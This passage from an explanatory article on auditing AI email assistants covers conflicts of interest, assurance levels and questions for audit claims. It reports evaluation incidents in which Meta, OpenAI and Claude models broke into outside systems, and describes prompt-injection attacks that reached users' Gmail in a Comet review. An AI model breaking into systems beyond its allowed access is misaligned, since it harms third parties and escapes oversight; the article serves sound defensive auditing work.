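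Even research on auditing can involve a conflict of interest. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems as the seventh most important priority in AI security. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, and helped design the research. They disclosed this, and the independent peer reviewers received the disclosure before they began their review. Readers can take the conflict into account, which they can't do when a company doesn't name its reviewer.

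### When the test itself causes harm

In the summer of 2026, Irregular inadvertently gave a Meta model access to the internet while testing the model's hacking abilities, and the model exploited a security vulnerability (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations.

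All these incidents happened during evaluations, not customer use, and the models were attempting hacking tasks that an email assistant's reviewers wouldn't normally set. But testing an email assistant could still harm outsiders. If a reviewer connects a real mailbox and a test injection works, the assistant may forward a real person's messages or pay a real bill.

Reviewers should use invented accounts and contacts, and a network rule outside the test environment should block every other destination. Someone also has to watch the test while it runs. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security firm Luta Security, told Fortune she was surprised by how long the companies took to notice what their models were doing.

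### Proposals for stronger review

Of the proposals, continuous testing would help an email assistant most directly. Suppose a reviewer sends 300 new hostile emails every day and the operator changes the model every six weeks. Each version would face 12,600 attempts, and if they all failed, the highest plausible success rate would be about 0.02%. Daily tests would also show quickly when an update had made the assistant easier to hijack. However, the count restarts with every new model, and the result covers only the kinds of attack the reviewer thought of.

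Brundage and colleagues combine continuous monitoring with four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. AVERI, a research institute that promotes audits of AI companies, led the work.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors can examine | Feasibility in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with limited internal information | Possible already |
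| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Key systems, internal safety documents, samples of logs and staff in several departments | Expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, detailed logs and any other area of concern | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance, closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

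The levels would make the phrase "independently audited" more informative by distinguishing a three-week review from a year-long one. AAL-3 comes close to having embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work within a company for long periods. They could see a risky change before it reached users, but might also grow reluctant to criticise people they worked with every day. Rotating the reviewers would reduce that risk but lose some of their knowledge.

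The framework covers account security in principle, since its information security category includes theft of user and customer data. But that category also includes theft of the models themselves, and the other categories range from weapons to emotional dependence on AI. An auditor could spend months on these other risks without testing the email assistant with a hostile message. The framework is also aimed at companies that build the most capable models. Most products in the AI Agent Index rely on someone else's model, so an audit of the model's developer might not include the connectors and token store of a small company that built an assistant on it.

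Several of the paper's authors have a professional interest in more auditing, including two who work for AIUC, which sells certificates and insurance for AI agents. That is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing the paper recommends, but not about the limits it describes, because those limits make the authors' own services look less conclusive.

Laws on advanced AI have a similarly broad focus. Brundage and colleagues compared their own risk categories with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and concluded that all three fully include information security. The comparison covers which risks the texts address. It doesn't establish whether they require an outside audit, or whether an auditor would have to test an email assistant by attacking it, so a company that complies with one of them still needs to have its assistant tested.

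### Questions to ask about an audit claim

Mondaq suggests asking what a SOC 2 report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. The same questions work for an assistant that a company advertises as "independently audited", with some additions about attacks. Trail of Bits' review of Comet shows what a fairly open company's answers look like:

| Question | Published answer for Comet |
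| --- | --- |
| Who did the review, and who paid? | Trail of Bits, hired by Perplexity |
| Which parts of the system did it cover? | The browser and its assistant, with attention to data moving between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers |
| When did it take place, and what has changed since? | April 2025, before launch; the account does not cover later versions |
| Did the reviewers try prompt injection? | Yes, with four techniques |
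| How many attempts did they make, and how many succeeded? | Five attacks worked; no success rates |
| What could a successful attacker reach? | The user's Gmail messages |
| Did the reviewers test the fixes? | No results published; Perplexity says it closed the gaps |
| Who decided what to publish? | Perplexity gave permission for the account |

A buyer should also ask which suppliers receive users' data and whether anyone has reviewed those suppliers. A company may have to keep some answers private until a flaw is fixed, but it can always give the reviewer's name, the dates and the scope. If it won't, a buyer has almost no reason to rely on its claim that the assistant was audited.
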